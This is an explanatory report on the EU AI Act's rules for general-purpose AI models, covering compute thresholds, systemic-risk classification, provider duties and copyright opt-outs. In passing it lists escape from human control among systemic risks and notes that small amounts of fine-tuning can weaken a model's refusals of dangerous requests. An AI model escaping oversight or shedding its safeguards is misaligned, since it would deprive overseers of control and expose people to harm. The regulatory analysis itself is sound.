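# The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models and their effect on access to frontier systems

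## What the Act regulates and what access means

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages that run to August 2028. Most of its articles concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot, a program that ranks job applications or the software in a medical device. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, the large trained models on which companies build many of these products. It places duties on companies that offer such models in the EU, wherever those companies are based, and heavier duties on those that offer the most capable models.

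Few of these companies are European. American companies produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30, according to The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. The same two countries also lead in the narrower category of "frontier" models, the most capable at a given time. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model, from the developer Anthropic, only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The EU's rules for models therefore fall mostly on foreign firms, and much of the rules' effect depends on what those firms decide to offer in Europe.

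### Models and the products built on them

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 99*, part of the Act's preamble, gives large generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, as the typical example. The Commission also uses the amount of training computation as a rough test of which models qualify.

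Under *Recital 97* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model becomes an AI system only when a developer adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that OpenAI built by adding a chat window, user accounts and other software to one of its GPT models. If a law firm's supplier built a contract-drafting tool on the same model, the Act would cover one model and two systems, and the duties for the model would continue to apply in both systems.

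The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the law. Software that decides who gets a loan is "high-risk" and must meet strict requirements, while most other software carries no extra duties. This method does not work for a model that can help with loan decisions, poetry and computer code alike, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators met this problem late. ChatGPT's popularity surprised them in 2023, when the Act was still under negotiation, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024).

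Two practical arguments support regulating the model itself. First, a company that builds on someone else's model cannot see how the maker trained it or where it tends to fail, but must still answer for its own product. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives this as a reason for making model developers hand over documentation. Second, some dangers arise from the model's own abilities, whichever product contains it. The Commission's examples include help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and escape from human control. The Act calls such dangers systemic risks, and a systemic-risk model is a general-purpose model whose capabilities are among the most advanced.

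The Act does not distinguish models from systems as clearly as its rules require. Article 3 now contains 70 definitions, including "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but does not define "AI model" on its own. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds the same gap across regulatory and technical frameworks, and argues that it creates practical difficulties when a law gives different duties to the makers of models and the makers of systems. For instance, a safeguard against dangerous requests may come from the model's training or from a separate filter in the software around it. Whether the safeguard counts as part of the model or the system matters a good deal if different companies make the model and the filter, but less if one company makes both and so carries both sets of duties.

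### Who owes the duties, and from when

The Act's duties for a model fall on its provider, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A downstream developer is a company that builds a product on someone else's model or modifies that model. The Act's own term, "downstream provider", also covers a company that builds a product on its own model. Under the Commission's reading, a downstream developer that modifies a model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification is very large.

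Most of the duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, and whether it offers the model for download, through a cloud service, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's computers. A developer that never sells its model separately but runs a consumer app on it in Europe has also placed the model on the market. Purely internal use is mostly exempt if it is not essential to a service for others and does not affect people's rights. However, Recital 97 says that systemic-risk models should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, which matters when a developer does not release its strongest model.

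The AI Office supervises model providers. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and Article 3 specifies that every reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Office has sole authority over the rules for general-purpose models, so a provider does not have to deal with 27 national regulators on these questions. National authorities supervise most products.

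The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the rule for older models in *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Date | General-purpose models | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions apply | First bans and rules on staff training apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties begin for newly marketed models | Deadline for member states to name their authorities |
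| 2 August 2026 | AI Office can enforce the duties, including with fines | Transparency rules apply; enforcement of the bans begins |
| 2 December 2026 | No change | New bans on sexual deepfakes without consent and child abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output |
| 2 August 2027 | Models marketed before 2 August 2025 must comply | Each member state should have a supervised test scheme running |
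| 2 December 2027 | No change | High-risk rules apply to listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | No change | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers had legal duties from August 2025, but the article on fines did not apply until August 2026, and the Commission asked them to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff in the meantime. After that period ended, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

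The extension to August 2027 depends on when a provider first marketed each model, so a company can still have time to bring an old model into compliance while its new one must already comply in full. Developers now replace their leading models several times a year, and few models from before August 2025 are near the frontier. The extension therefore mainly helps providers of older models that remain on sale or inside existing products.

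### What the 2026 amendment changed

The last two dates in the table come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The law delayed those rules by 16 months for the listed uses and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. According to its preamble, the delay was needed because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were late, and without them companies could not easily know what compliance required. The law also gave makers of generative systems already on the market four more months to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output.

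The amendment postponed rules for high-risk products but not for general-purpose models. Articles 51 to 55, which classify models and set out their providers' duties, are unchanged, and the enforcement date is still 2 August 2026. The only change in Chapter V is to Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, and providers may follow it to show that they meet their duties. Previously, the Commission could approve such a code by a formal legal act. Now it assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result, and providers can still rely on a code that passes.

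The amendment strengthened the AI Office's authority over some products. Article 75 now makes the Office the only supervisor, under the Act, of a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both. The rule also applies when the two makers belong to the same corporate group, so a developer cannot change its supervisor by training the model in one subsidiary and selling the app through another. The Office also now supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, as defined in the EU's Digital Services Act. It can order the companies to give it access to these systems and can inspect their premises in the EU.

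National authorities still supervise several kinds of product that a company builds on its own model, including those in regulated goods, critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and banks provide. They also generally supervise products from downstream developers. If OpenAI offers a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a travel company builds a booking assistant on that model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the assistant, unless the assistant is part of a very large platform. A foreign developer that wants to launch its own assistant across Europe therefore deals with one authority under the AI Act, when it might have dealt with many, though other authorities still enforce data protection and competition law.

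### The EU as a market gatekeeper

A market gatekeeper, as the term is used here, is a jurisdiction that sets conditions for selling to its buyers. The EU can set conditions for offering a model to customers in Germany or Poland without hosting a laboratory or having any authority over what happens in California or Hangzhou. Its leverage is the value of those customers. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, which sometimes happens because a company finds it simplest to follow them everywhere or because other legislatures copy them.

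The Act's duties apply mainly to models that a provider places on the EU market. The EU can refuse a model entry to that market, but nothing in the Act requires a developer to offer one there. A company that dislikes the conditions can comply, negotiate, release a reduced product late, or stay out of the market.

"Market gatekeeper" here means the EU itself, but EU law already uses "gatekeeper" in another sense. Under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law of 2022, gatekeepers are large companies, such as Alphabet, Apple and Meta, whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach their customers. Companies that the Commission designates as gatekeepers may not engage in certain practices, such as favouring their own services over those of rivals. Alphabet can be a gatekeeper to the businesses that rely on its search engine and also have to satisfy the EU's conditions as a seller of AI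 models.

### Three kinds of access

"Access to frontier models" can mean several things, and the Act bears on each of them in its own way.

Commercial access is the ability to buy, download or use a model on the open market. A software firm in Lyon has it when it opens an account with OpenAI and pays for each request to a GPT model. The Act affects this access by placing conditions on the provider. These conditions add work before a launch, which may delay the launch or make a small market less worthwhile, but they also require the provider to give the firm documentation it might otherwise never see.

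Inspection access is a regulator's or evaluator's access to a model in order to test it. The Act gives the AI Office a new power to obtain access to models for evaluation, which it has had since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes. If the Office suspected that a model gave dangerous help with cyberattacks, it could demand to run its own tests. Before that date, it relied on developers to grant access voluntarily. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that access would "become mandatory" only in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The power applies to providers, and a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market, so the legal basis for inspection is strongest when a model is already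 commercially available.

Trusted access is the use of a restricted model by organisations that its developer or a government has approved. It matters most for withheld models, which a developer uses only internally or gives to selected partners, often because it considers them too dangerous for general release. According to the same Agence Europe report, Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. An agency with such access can look for weaknesses in European networks before attackers do, but the decision to offer it was Anthropic's. The Act gives hospitals, banks and public bodies in Europe no right to trusted access and no procedure for applying for it.

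## Which models are covered

A provider must determine whether each model is general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk. The Act defines both categories by what a model can do, which is hard to measure before the model exists, so developers rely mainly on two thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. The Commission generally expects a model that generates language, images or video to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as much.

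The higher number is law because it is in Article 51 of the Act. The lower one comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the Act and will enforce it. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from the end of July, still gives 10^23 as the lower number.

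### The test for a general-purpose model

The definition in Article 3 gives no way of measuring how general or competent a model is. The Commission decided it could not draw up a workable list of tasks and chose an indicative test instead. A model meets the test if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), or produce images or video from text. The Commission gives language special weight because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and so tends to handle more kinds of task than a model that only generates images.

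The threshold derives from Recital 98, under which a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose. Parameters are the values in a model that are set during training. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and the estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Its draft had set the threshold at 10^22, as *EU AI Act unpacked 27* from Freshfields notes. The Commission raised it after concluding that the smallest models in its original sample were university and non-profit research projects, which did not represent the models that the Act should cover.

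A model that only transcribes speech, only plays chess or only forecasts the weather is not general-purpose, even if its training used 10^24 FLOP. A model below the compute threshold is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do a wide range of tasks well.

### Estimating training compute

For a common type of language model, the dense transformer, a developer can estimate training compute from two figures that it knows before training starts:

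C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make the model's prediction and about four to work out how to correct the model.

For a model with 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the first threshold. About 4% more data would put it over. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so the developer could not be sure which side of the threshold its model was on. The model's capabilities would be a better guide, since a model of this size that writes, translates and programs competently might be general-purpose even below the threshold.

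A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has an estimated training compute of 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 3.6 times the second threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the model would still exceed it if the estimate were off by 30%.

The amount of training data matters as well as the model's size. In the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens falls below the first threshold, while one with only 600 million parameters is above it because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and applying the formula to all their parameters would give too high a figure.

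A developer can instead estimate training compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The European Commission does this for a billion-parameter model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At 989 trillion operations a second per chip and 50% utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, the 400-billion-parameter model would need about 20 million chip-hours, or about six weeks on 20,000 chips.

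### The presumption of systemic risk

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. This count generally includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities before deployment, whereas the count for the first threshold includes only computation that directly updates the model's parameters. The Commission's guidelines classify the main items as follows.

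| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach this one | No |
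| Training separate models that score this one's answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something | No |

The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate model. Developers often train a released model further and sell the result under a new name. The European Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general abilities, as a single model, so the provider must add up compute across versions. A version released today can still benefit from the August 2027 deadline if it derives from a model that was on the market before August 2025. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a release qualifies, because that can depend on unpublished training details.

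### Notification and the right to object

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips and plan their data well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the large pre-training run starts. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would normally have to notify the Commission before training was complete. It would report the estimate to two significant digits, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how it was calculated. A developer that plans to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission yet, but must keep tracking its compute in case later training adds another 10^24 FLOP.

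When a provider submits its notification, it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. Its most direct argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which it can support with benchmark scores, or with forecast scores if training is unfinished. The Commission also advises it to supply details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission then considers whether this evidence "manifestly" calls into question the presumption of systemic risk, taking into account how far the model exceeds the threshold.

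If a model could give useful instructions for a cyberattack, the Commission considers that it poses systemic risk even if its developer has trained it to refuse. The provider must keep managing that risk, though the safeguards may count towards meeting its duties.

Those duties apply from the moment the model qualifies, even if the provider objects, and end only when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the objection. If the Commission plans to reject the objection, it sends the provider a draft of the decision, and the provider can respond before the decision becomes final. A provider whose objection succeeds must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance if further training makes the model much more capable.

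This procedure should become more useful as models improve. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of ability, so a model near the frontier one year may be well behind it two years later. Its developer could then cite this gap, even though the model's compute figure would be the same.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model that hasn't passed 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts. It can do so only if it finds, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. These criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, and benchmark results. They also include how autonomously a model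 can act and which tools it can use, which matters for AI agents that carry out long tasks.

Reach is another criterion. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of individual users also matters. A popular model could therefore be a candidate for designation even if a few others outperformed it.

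The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can still designate the model. The duties then apply from the date when the model first qualified, and the provider risks a fine.

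Article 51 covers any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But the European Commission does not expect providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to notify it or meet the systemic-risk duties unless it has designated the model. A developer that trained a frontier model efficiently enough to stay below that threshold could therefore release it without meeting those duties and wait to see whether the Commission designated it.

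### When a downstream developer becomes a provider

When the guidelines came out, a Commission spokesperson said that most European companies working with these models adapt existing ones, and that those making small modifications should not have to meet all of a provider's obligations, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A downstream developer becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

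For the model with 400 billion parameters, the threshold is a third of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. By the same formula, a company would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion further tokens to exceed it. A law firm's supplier that fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens of contracts would use 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about 5,000 times less than the threshold, and would not become a provider under this test. A company that crossed the threshold would take on the systemic-risk duties and would itself have to notify the Commission, because the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities.

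Downstream developers often do not know how much compute the original training used. If they cannot estimate it either, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold: about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for others. In the example, the limit would fall from 5 trillion tokens to about 1.4 trillion. A provider that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave its customers with a stricter limit, though 1.4 trillion tokens is still far more than most companies would use to adapt a model.

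It is not always clear who carries out the modification, because some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API while keeping it on their own computers. The European Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the model's weights (its trained parameters) an important factor.

The one-third test works best for modifications that add general ability, since these tend to need a lot of data. It is less reliable for identifying dangerous modifications, because a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal to answer dangerous requests while using far less than a third of the original compute. Whoever makes such a modification might still count as a provider under the broader standard of a significant change in systemic risk, but the guidelines give no example of this. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the one-third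 test and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

### How well compute tracks capability

Compute has a practical advantage over capability tests because a developer can calculate it before training begins. Capability tests need at least a partly trained model, and their results depend on which tasks testers choose and how hard they try to bring out the model's abilities. Compute also combines a model's size with the amount of its training data, both of which have generally risen with capability. Even so, the European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy". LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), a legal news summary, says that more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning undermine compute thresholds.

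Distillation is the clearest case. A developer uses a large parent model to train a small student model, which can acquire much of the parent's skill at particular tasks. If the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of text to train a student with 8 billion parameters, generating the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the student on this text and a trillion other tokens adds 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The total is about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold, because the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the parent does not count. If one company makes both models, it is less clear that the student stays below the threshold, because the guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

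In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a training program rewards its successful attempts. The computation that updates the model counts toward its total, but the computation used to train any separate model that scores the attempts does not. Even when the count is complete, two models with equal totals may differ widely in what they can do, because a well-chosen set of tasks may improve a model's programming or mathematics far more than the same amount of compute used on ordinary text.

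The Act's threshold covers only computation used before deployment, so it excludes inference-time reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Such reasoning uses more computation on each request and often produces better answers.

More efficient training methods lower the compute needed for a given level of ability. If they halved it every year, a developer could match the 400-billion-parameter model after two years with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the presumption would not apply. This may be consistent with the Act's aims, because by then that level of ability might no longer be among the most advanced. But a model that poses the dangers the Act addresses, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, still poses them after better models appear. Replacing compute with a better proxy would not solve this problem, because the Act's definition of systemic risk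 depends on how a model ranks among its contemporaries.

All these developments let capable models fall below the threshold, but growing training budgets push more models over it, including some that are not at the frontier. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They thought the 10^25 FLOP threshold may have been appropriate when the Act passed and it covered a handful of models, but warned that it could soon go out of date.

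Current counts of models above the threshold are unreliable. One report from the technology website Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) gave 12 for April 2026, while the site's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave more than 30 a month later. Both attributed their figures to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training. The difference is more likely to reflect different ways of counting than 18 or more new models. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outside counts rely partly on estimates. Still, there is little doubt that the number is rising. In April 2026 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months.

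Under the Act, the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold, and a provider can contest the classification of a weaker model above it. Officials must consider each model individually, and LexisNexis' summary describes the Commission as under-resourced. Designation also depends on evidence about models that developers have no duty to report.

The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the whole Act. Article 51(3), as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires it to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies.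 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one.

Raising the threshold would deal with only one of the two problems. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover the model with 400 billion parameters or many models that have dropped behind the frontier. But a distilled or unusually efficient model would be even further below the threshold than it is now, so the Commission would have to rely on designation more often. Adding capability benchmarks could address both problems, but it would make the rules somewhat less predictable, because a developer cannot know its model's scores for certain until it has trained the model.

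## What every provider must do

Article 53 of the Act requires the provider of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to downstream developers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. None of these duties sets a standard of safety or performance. Three require the provider to document or disclose information, and only the copyright policy directly affects how the provider builds the model.

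The table summarises the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page and the Commission's answers to common questions.

| Duty | Who sees the result | When | Does it apply to open-source models without systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | AI Office, and national authorities through it | On request | No |
| Information for downstream developers (Annex XII) | Companies that intend to build on the model | When they plan to integrate it | No |
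| Copyright policy | AI Office, if it asks | In place once the model is on the market | Yes |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | By the day the model goes on the market | Yes |

The Code of Practice covers the first two duties in its Transparency chapter and the third in its Copyright chapter. The summary has its own official template. A provider that doesn't follow the Code must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

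### Documentation for the AI Office

The technical documentation covers the model's design, training, testing and evaluation results. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) requires the provider to describe the type and origin of the training data, how it obtained, selected and filtered the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and detectable biases. The provider must also record the training compute, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The level of detail depends on the model's size and risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*.

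The provider must keep its technical documentation up to date but has to send it only when the AI Office asks. National authorities that need the information can request it through the Office. Both must keep trade secrets confidential, so competitors don't see the data sources and compute that a provider discloses to regulators. The compute figure also helps the Office check whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP.

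The Code's Transparency chapter turns the list into a single Model Documentation Form, which marks the items meant for the AI Office, for national authorities and for downstream developers. A company that signs the chapter completes the form when it puts the model on the market and keeps old versions of the form for ten years. A developer would record much of this information anyway, but tracing data that its staff collected years earlier is probably harder.

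A signatory that does not know how much energy training consumed must give an estimate on the form. If it lacks critical facts about the hardware or compute, it must say which facts are missing, and the AI Office makes its own estimate, as the European Commission explains. There is no binding method for measuring energy use yet. The Commission consulted on one in 2026, covering both training and later use, and the results may also support an energy label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

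### Information for downstream developers

If a company in Milan uses an American model to build software that ranks job applicants, its product must meet the Act's high-risk rules from December 2027. Without Article 53, the company would depend on the supplier to publish information about the model or agree to provide it by contract. A small software firm usually could not negotiate for more information, though a bank might.

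The Act requires the supplier to give the Milan company enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own legal duties. The minimum information, listed in *Annex XII*, includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the release date and how the model works with other software and hardware. It also includes the technical means needed to integrate the model, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and information about the training data. If the supplier forbids use in hiring, for instance, the company could learn this before spending a year on the product.

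Signatories to the Code publish a contact point for such requests and normally answer within 14 days. A downstream developer that gets no proper answer can complain to the AI Office.

The supplier may still protect its trade secrets, and Annex XII does not list test results, which appear only in the file for regulators. A customer could argue that it cannot understand a model's limitations without them, but the Act doesn't specify how much the supplier must share. Even with the test results, the Milan company would need to test the model on Italian applications itself. Article 53 gives the company more information about the model but leaves it just as dependent on the supplier, because it doesn't oblige the supplier to keep selling the model or to hold its price.

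### The copyright policy

Training a model usually involves copying texts, images or other works, many of them under copyright. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows such copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information. The exception covers only works the developer can lawfully access, and rightsholders can opt out by reserving their rights. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for using state-of-the-art technology to find and respect these opt-outs.

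The Code's Copyright chapter makes this more specific. When signatories use crawlers to collect web pages, the crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what crawlers may not collect, and other established machine-readable opt-outs. Signatories must not bypass paywalls or crawl sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent commercial pirates. They also take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and they name a contact for complaints. They do not have to publish the policy, though the Code encourages them to publish a summary.

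Lawyers still disagree about what counts as a valid opt-out. The prevailing view is that a sentence in ordinary language on a website isn't machine-readable. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, a German court took the opposite view at first instance in a photographer's case against LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets. If the court is right, a crawler that checks only robots.txt would miss some valid opt-outs.

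Respecting every opt-out may not be enough either. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the judgment confirms that the exception can cover training, as long as the model does not memorise the works.

### Training outside the EU

Most providers train their models outside the EU. Recital 106 of the Act says they must still respect the opt-out if they sell in the EU, "irrespective of the jurisdiction" where the copying took place, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) puts it. The aim is fair competition. Without this rule, a developer in Paris would have to leave out the articles of a French newspaper that had opted out, while a developer in California could train on them and sell the better model to the same customers.

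Critics object that this exports EU copyright law. Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs the copying done there. American law has no equivalent opt-out and may permit the Californian developer's copying as fair use. Training a separate large model for Europe is too expensive, so the developer would have to respect European opt-outs in the model it sold everywhere or give up the European market.

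A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty alone, and Article 53 requires a policy for complying only with *Union* copyright law. If that law does not apply to copying in California, a provider can argue that its policy need not cover such copying. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) examined this conflict before the duties took effect.

Defenders of the recital reply that the Act sets a condition for selling a model in Europe, as the EU does for imported toys and chemicals. The Act leaves the Californian developer free to copy what it likes and sell elsewhere, and it gives the French newspaper no right to sue over copying in California. The wording of Article 53 also gives the defenders some support because it expressly mentions the opt-out, and the requirement would achieve little if it did not apply to the foreign companies that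 train most of the models. Their argument is a good answer to the charge that the EU is legislating for California, but a weaker answer to the practical complaint that one opt-out in Europe can still change a model sold worldwide.

The EU's Court of Justice has not settled the matter. In its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher says Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and reproduced them in Gemini's answers. The publisher's example is an answer about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

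On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles, and he did not consider training an "online use" of press publications, which is what the publisher's right covers. He added that EU law generally permits training under the text-and-data-mining exception (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Developers must still have lawful access to the works, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites (Cornelißen, *EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026). If the judges agree, the opt-out will be a publisher's main legal way to keep freely available articles out of training, and a provider's policy for finding opt-outs will matter more.

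Szpunar was less favourable to Google on chatbots that retrieve articles to answer a question. Such a chatbot may infringe a publisher's rights if it gets around a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. According to Rijo, the dolphin answer probably does not meet this test.

The location of training came up at the hearing when Szpunar asked Google about the applicable law, according to IE-Forum's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also discusses whether EU law can protect works against training abroad, but only in the part on hypothetical questions, where he says that some of his views are provisional. His opinion does not bind the judges, who are still deliberating and may well decide the case without ruling on foreign training. Even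 a full answer might not settle what Article 53 requires, because the case concerns the copyright directive.

### The public summary of training content

A rightsholder who doesn't know what went into a model cannot easily tell whether its provider respected an opt-out. The public summary of training content is meant to help with this and with data protection claims. The Commission published the template for the summary in July 2025 and calls it a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

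In the summary of training data, the provider first identifies itself, its EU representative if it needs one, the model and any older model it builds on, and gives the types and approximate amount of training data. It then describes the data by source: public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. The last part covers data processing, including how the provider respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. Slaughter and May's *Just in time* says that the summary must appear on the provider's website and wherever the provider publicly distributes the model, and that providers need to disclose less about licensed data.

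According to Pinsent Masons, the provider lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it scraped from them, though smaller companies can list fewer. A large newspaper may therefore find its website on the list, but a photographer with a small site probably won't, and neither can find out which articles or pictures the provider used. Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025) call this "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail" in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. According to Maynard's *EU AI Act*, there is also no central register, so anyone looking for their own work has to search provider by provider.

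Early in 2026, only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*. When enforcement began in August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker now covers 80. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines did more to get providers to publish than the legal duty had a year earlier, though some of the increase may reflect new models and a more thorough search.

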